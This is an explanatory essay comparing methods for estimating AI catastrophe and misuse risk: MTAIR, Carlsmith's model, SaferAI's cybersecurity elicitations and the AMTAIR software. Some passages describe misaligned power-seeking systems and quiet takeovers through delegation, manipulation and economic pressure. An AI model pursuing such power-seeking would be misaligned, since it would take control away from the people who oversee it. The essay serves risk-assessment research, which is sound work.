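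The participants took "alignment is hard" to mean both that at least one APS system somewhere would be misaligned and that any given deployed system would have a reasonable chance of being misaligned. This reading makes the argument coherent, but it allows careful developers to have aligned systems while reckless competitors have misaligned ones. The participants' proposal to split the proposition in two would make this possibility easier to see. Some participants also wanted the model to be clearer about what happens if developers detect misalignment before deployment.

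The ambiguity makes the next question harder. To estimate the chance of high-impact failures, an expert has to consider worlds where aligned systems are already helping with defence, where early accidents have led to a strong response, where a misaligned system improves too quickly for anyone to react, and where AI advances slowly but every system is misaligned. If, to simplify, aligned defenders exist in half of the relevant worlds, and large-scale damage is 30% likely there and 90% likely elsewhere, the correct answer is 60%. An expert who holds these beliefs but forgets about the defenders will say 90%.

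Carlsmith chose the trillion-dollar threshold, about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina, as a sign of serious failure. It caused a different problem, because the participants could imagine takeovers that didn't first cause that much damage. A system that seemed aligned might acquire resources legally as people delegated more power to it, or a quiet coup might rely on manipulation and economic pressure. The participants also wondered whether money spent on defence should count as damage. An expert who thinks a quiet takeover is the main danger could reasonably give the fourth proposition a low probability, and the model's estimate of catastrophic risk would then be low.

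The participants also compared APS systems with transformative AI (TAI) and AGI. TAI is usually defined by its effects on the world, such as very rapid economic growth, and AGI by human-level performance across many tasks. A system that matches people at everything they can do in under a minute could count as AGI under some definitions, yet be unable to plan a takeover. Researchers disagree about the order of the three. According to the summary, Kokotajlo expected APS systems to come before TAI and perhaps before AGI, while the researcher Matthew Barnett expected AGI first, then APS systems, then TAI.

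This makes it risky to fill in the first proposition with a published AGI forecast, although most of the available forecasts are about AGI. The superforecasters gave an 80% chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070, but a 40% chance of AGI by then. The definitions differ, so both answers could be right, but Carlsmith wasn't sure that the differences justified such a large gap. Using the AGI figure in place of the APS figure would halve the final risk estimate.

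Even the order in which a system gains the three APS properties could matter. If it understands its strategic situation before it can plan well, it might make clumsy attempts at manipulation that people notice and learn from. If it gains advanced capabilities first, it might design a biological weapon without any plan to take power. Carlsmith's argument doesn't cover the second case, or disasters caused by rapid social or technological change in which no system seeks power.

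The participants thought the model leaned towards optimism because catastrophe required every step to happen, but they didn't want to replace it with one that leaned towards pessimism. They also recommended giving the outside view the same weight as Carlsmith's argument, which was more than it had by default. One of their reasons was that financial markets didn't seem to be pricing in near-term transformative AI, an observation that was reasonable in 2023 but soon became outdated.

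## Later projects that sought a number for every node

MTAIR put off asking for probabilities because experts might not have understood its terms in the same way. If vague questions were the main obstacle, a project with narrower questions should be able to get a number for every node, but narrower questions would help much less if the problem was node-by-node elicitation itself. SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has since partly tested this by designing a node-by-node method and trying it on cyberattacks. Another project, AMTAIR, used language models to extract the numbers from written arguments instead of interviewing experts.

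### Cutting the risk into scenarios

*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* covers the whole debate about catastrophe from advanced AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) instead divides one field of risk into scenarios, each with a particular kind of attacker, target and attack. For cybersecurity, its lists of attackers, targets and attacks allow 560 combinations. The SaferAI team removed unrealistic combinations and near-duplicates, favoured attacks with a historical record, and kept nine, including ransomware against small businesses.

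Every scenario uses the same basic formula:

$$\text{damage per year} = \text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker} \times P(\text{success}) \times \text{damage per success}.$$

The probability that an attack succeeds is itself the product of the probabilities of its necessary steps, because every one of them must succeed. Experts estimate each step's probability assuming the previous step has succeeded.

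The team starts with a baseline for a world in which attackers get little or no help from AI, based on incident reports and crime statistics. A specialist then reviews it. To test whether a reviewer would notice errors, the team changed three of the twelve probabilities in one review, along with the reasons for them. The reviewer objected to all three. One reviewer isn't much evidence, but the result is more encouraging than that of the experiment by Hassall and colleagues, in which users left most of their draft tables unchanged.

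The experts then estimate how AI changes the baseline. The questions describe an AI by the hardest task it can solve on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems. Experts assume that the AI succeeds at this task more than nine times out of ten and mostly fails at anything harder. A question might ask how likely attackers are to succeed at a certain step if they have full access to an AI whose hardest solvable task is X. Experts answer each question for about five tasks of increasing difficulty.

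Deciding how finely to divide a scenario takes judgment. Small steps are easier to think about and show where the risk comes from, but a list of steps will miss some routes that an expert would have allowed for in an overall judgment. Two experts may also imagine different methods of attack, and their combined answers can describe an attack that neither had in mind. The team kept dividing until an expert could estimate each step, but left a step whole if there were data on how often it succeeds and none on how it succeeds.

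For each question, experts give four numbers: a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two. For example, an expert might answer 30%, with a range of 15% to 50% and 80% confidence. Letting experts state their own confidence, instead of asking everyone for a 90% range, is meant to reduce overconfidence.

The team collects these numbers with the IDEA protocol, in which experts answer privately before and after a discussion. The experts also write down their reasons, and superforecasters question them about their reasons when the group meets online.

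The same group of experts answers every question in a model. In each simulation run, the software picks one expert and draws every value from that person's distributions. This avoids a flaw in MTAIR's 2023 model, where one simulated expert could combine the views of several reviewers.

### What nine experts produced

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who took part worked on a single model, the one about ransomware against small businesses. It has ten factors with five benchmark tasks for each, so every expert had 50 estimates to make. Each estimate required four numbers, which made 200 numbers per round and 400 over the two rounds. The team found that one model can take an expert up to a month of part-time work.

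The experts agreed much more closely on probabilities than on quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack. Their estimates of quantities also varied more as the AI in the question became more capable. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no such limit.

The team also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guess was far from the group's average, as they might if they took the disagreement as a sign that they could be wrong. For each expert, it calculated the rank correlation between the width of the range and the distance from the average. A score of 1 would mean that the expert's widest ranges always went with the most unusual guesses, and 0 would mean no such pattern. Scores ran from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38. A narrow range from one expert may therefore not mean the same thing as a narrow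 range from another, though a low score doesn't prove overconfidence, since an outlier can be right.

Some answers looked like mistakes. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently without taking it into account. Another gave the same answer for all five tasks, although a more capable AI should normally be more useful to an attacker. Some questions also required difficult mental arithmetic, because an attacker may have to repeat the same kind of step several times. If there are four similar barriers and a 90% chance of getting past each, the chance of getting past them all is 66%, but an expert who pictures only one barrier will say 90%.

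For the other eight models, the team had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five invented cybersecurity specialists. One human expert then checked the results for implausible values. On the ransomware model, which has both kinds of answers, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their quantities were up to 70% lower. Because the model multiplies these quantities, the total would be 37 times lower if the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage were all 70% lower. In the team's comparison, the human experts sometimes expected an increase in risk more than ten times as large as the simulated experts did, and nobody knows which group was closer to the truth.

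The simulated experts also produced a strange result. In two of their eight models, giving attackers the AI of 2025 reduced the risk. Their written reasons mentioned that AI tools can get in an attacker's way, but the shape of their ranges also contributed. For a quantity, the software fits a distribution whose mean is

$$\mu = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6},$$

where $m$ is the best guess and $a$ and $b$ are the ends of the distribution. Suppose the baseline has a best guess of 2, with ends at 1 and 15. Its mean is 4. If a simulated expert thinks AI raises the best guess to 2.2 but gives ends of 1.5 and 3, the mean falls to 2.2. The expert meant that AI makes things slightly worse, and the model concludes that it nearly halves the damage.

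Narrower questions helped because the nine experts could give numbers without first agreeing on what counts as HLMI or a mesa-optimizer, so the wording of MTAIR's questions explains part of its difficulty. But gathering estimates still took a lot of work. About four in five of the invited experts didn't take part, and the team got human estimates of AI's effect for only one model in nine. MTAIR's diagram was much larger than any of these models, and many of its nodes concern things with no historical baseline. Murray and colleagues also advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

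### Would one direct question do better?

In 2026, a commenter on the forum post *Quantitative AI risk assessment* raised a more basic objection. The commenter suggested showing cybersecurity experts a new AI model, telling them everything it can do and asking them for the median annual damage. The commenter expected their answers to be more accurate than a total calculated from many small estimates, but still wanted the experts to explain their reasoning so that others could check it.

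One of the critic's reasons was that benchmark scores leave out most of what experts could know about an AI model. The critic found the scores of Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, not very informative about its potential impact. Jakub Krys, a co-author of the cybersecurity study, agreed that relying on two benchmarks was probably the main limitation of the current approach. Some experts had told the team that a benchmark task had little to do with the step they were estimating. Experts therefore had to guess what else an AI could do if it could solve a particular task, even though the questions were clear about the outcome. The team planned to add other indicators, including tests on realistic simulated networks, analysis of transcripts and records of real incidents.

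Better indicators wouldn't answer the critic's other main point, which was that the factors affect each other. If attacks become very profitable, more people will attempt them, and victims will spend more on defence. The model treats the number of attackers and the chance of success as independent. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 50% chance that AI makes a type of attack profitable. If it does, there will be ten times as many attempts and 40% will succeed. If it doesn't, the number of attempts will stay the same and 10% will succeed. Counting today's attempts as 1, the expected number of successes is

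$$0.5 \times (10 \times 0.4) + 0.5 \times (1 \times 0.1) = 2.05.$$

Multiplying the averages gives $5.5 \times 0.25 \approx 1.4$, about a third too low. Drawing all the values from one expert doesn't fix the error, because the link is between two things that the same expert is unsure about. A stronger response from defenders could instead make the result too high. Krys said that the team could model such links, but that experts would then have to estimate even more numbers.

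The critic thought an estimate most needed to account for everything that could greatly change the answer, such as governments intervening once losses became very high or defenders using AI to find their own flaws. An expert who gives a direct estimate can allow for these factors, but the decomposed model accounts for them only if someone has included them. Murray and colleagues set the allowance for unlisted routes to zero for simplicity.

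Krys replied that experts found narrow questions easier to answer and to agree on. The critic didn't think agreement was a good reason to prefer them. If experts agree on every small question but not on the total, the critic argued, they must disagree about how to combine the answers, and using the organisers' formula hides that disagreement. Krys answered that narrow questions at least make it easier to get everyone to interpret a question the same way first, but accepted that a mixture of interpretations might improve the average, and said the team hadn't tested this.

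The critic has a good case if the only aim is to predict total damage. A direct estimate is much less useful to someone deciding which step of an attack to defend against, and Krys gave helping with that decision as one of the model's main purposes. You could ask experts which steps matter most, but it would be harder to see exactly where they disagreed.

The evidence doesn't settle which method is more accurate. Krys cited a textbook that refers to three studies favouring decomposition, but they date from 1988 to 1996 and may not apply to this kind of model. The choice of method made a large difference to superforecasters' answers to Carlsmith's questions, but those forecasts run to 2070, so nobody can score them yet.

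A fair comparison would randomly divide experts into two groups and give both the same detailed description of an AI model. One group would answer the decomposed questions, and the other would estimate the outcome directly and give reasons. The outcome would have to be measurable soon, such as reported losses from one type of attack over the next year. It could also be the result of a controlled trial of how much AI helps people complete a security exercise. Murray and colleagues hope to register predictions for such trials in advance. They expect trials to give clearer feedback than crime figures, because AI and crime are changing so fast that it is hard to tell how much one affects the other.

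Either method could be more accurate on a single outcome by chance, so the comparison would need a few dozen outcomes. Both methods should also have the same budget, because the money that pays one expert to work part-time for a month could buy direct estimates from many people, and an average of more people's forecasts is usually more accurate. Krys wanted to use both methods and check the decomposed estimates against the direct ones, but said the team lacked the time and the money to pay the experts.

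Even if decomposition proved better in cybersecurity, it might not work for MTAIR's subject. Murray and colleagues aim for their method to also cover loss of control over AI, but they note that a baseline without AI doesn't really apply there. In the 2026 exchange, Krys wrote that the team was taking a very different and more qualitative approach to loss of control. This suggests that scope was a real problem for MTAIR, since a team with experience of node-by-node elicitation chose another method for the risk closest to MTAIR's subject.

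### Taking the numbers from written arguments

Meyer (2025) built the software AMTAIR ("Automating Transformative AI Risk Modeling") for a master's thesis in philosophy and economics, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*. Meyer wanted to reduce the labour of turning an argument into a network, and estimated in the thesis chapter *Context and Theoretical Foundations* that each model took 200 to 400 expert-hours by MTAIR's manual method. The chapter also lists structured expert interviews among MTAIR's sources of probabilities, but MTAIR's own publications don't report any estimates from such interviews.

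In AMTAIR, a language model first reads a text, lists its main claims and records which ones influence which others. The software then writes the probability questions that the resulting network needs, and the language model answers them from the text. The model can copy a figure if the author gives one, but has to choose a number if the author only writes "likely".

In *AMTAIR*, the chapter on the software, Meyer describes a test on Carlsmith's report. The resulting network had 23 nodes and 29 arrows, and the software generated over 100 questions. Many of these overlap because they cover the probabilities of both "yes" and "no". But even if every node has only two possible values, a network of that size needs at least 59 separate numbers, compared with six in Carlsmith's main argument. The language model used Carlsmith's figures where it could and filled in the rest with its own guesses.

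The published extract from this network appears to contain an error. It lists probabilities of 20.8% for permanent human disempowerment, 95% for catastrophe given disempowerment, and 5% for catastrophe overall. The first two figures imply an overall probability of about 20%, not 5%. The 20.8% is exactly the product of Carlsmith's first three answers (0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40), so it seems to be on the wrong node. Multiplying it by his next two answers gives 5.4% for disempowerment, which fits the overall 5%.

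A table for a much simpler example, about rain, a sprinkler and wet grass, has a similar error. It gives wet grass a probability of 32.2%, but according to the table's other entries, that is the probability that the sprinkler is on. Software could catch both errors by recalculating each node from its parents.

To see how much people would agree, Meyer asked Johannes Meyer and Jelena Meyer, who both had experience in formal logic and argument analysis, to turn a paper by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen into networks by hand. They worked independently (see also *Bucknall Case Study*, an appendix to the thesis). Their networks had very similar structures, but some probabilities differed by as much as 30 percentage points. One reason is that the paper often uses words such as "may", which Meyer thought a reasonable reader could take to mean anything from 40% to 70%. Each person needed four to six hours,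 while AMTAIR processed the paper in under two minutes.

The thesis doesn't give a measured accuracy for AMTAIR. It mentions 70–80% structural accuracy only as a level at which the software could be useful. For Carlsmith's report, Meyer wrote that the software's probabilities fell within the range of human readings. That range is easy to fall within if human readings can be 30 points apart.

A larger test could measure how well AMTAIR recovers what an author wrote, but it wouldn't show what the author believes. Authors leave out claims they consider obvious, and they rarely discuss what would happen if their main assumptions were false, although a network needs probabilities for those cases too. They also change their minds. A perfect extraction from Carlsmith's 2021 report would miss the higher estimate he gave a year later. And if a text uses "alignment" in two senses, extraction provides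 no way to check with the author which one they meant.

In a later chapter, *Discussion*, Meyer acknowledged that the software misses connections that authors leave unstated, and recommended that people review its output. Meyer argued that the realistic alternative is often no formal model, since few people take the time to build one by hand. This is a reasonable defence of using AMTAIR to produce first drafts, but MTAIR had already drawn its diagram and mostly lacked experts' own answers.

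An interviewer could get some of those answers by showing the author an AMTAIR draft and asking what is wrong with it. The author might accept a plausible number without much thought, so the interviewer should plant a few false ones, as the SaferAI team did with its reviewer. If the author missed them, the interviewer would know not to treat the other numbers as the author's own.

### The projects compared

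| Project | Scope | Clarity of the questions | Source of the numbers | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTAIR's large diagram (2021–22) | Most of the debate about AI catastrophe | Many disputed terms | Some data, earlier reports and the team's placeholders | Structure published; no formal elicitation of outside experts |
| MTAIR's smaller model (2023) | One route to catastrophe | Defined propositions that people still read differently | Existing reviews of Carlsmith's report | Working model; some reviewers' answers incomplete |
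| SaferAI's cybersecurity models (2025) | Nine types of cyberattack | Clear outcomes, but benchmark tasks of uncertain relevance | Data and specialist review for baselines; nine experts for one model and a language model for eight | All nine models run; human elicitation of AI's effect finished for one |
| AMTAIR (2025) | One written argument at a time | No clearer than the text | Authors' figures and a language model's guesses | Working prototype; accuracy not measured |
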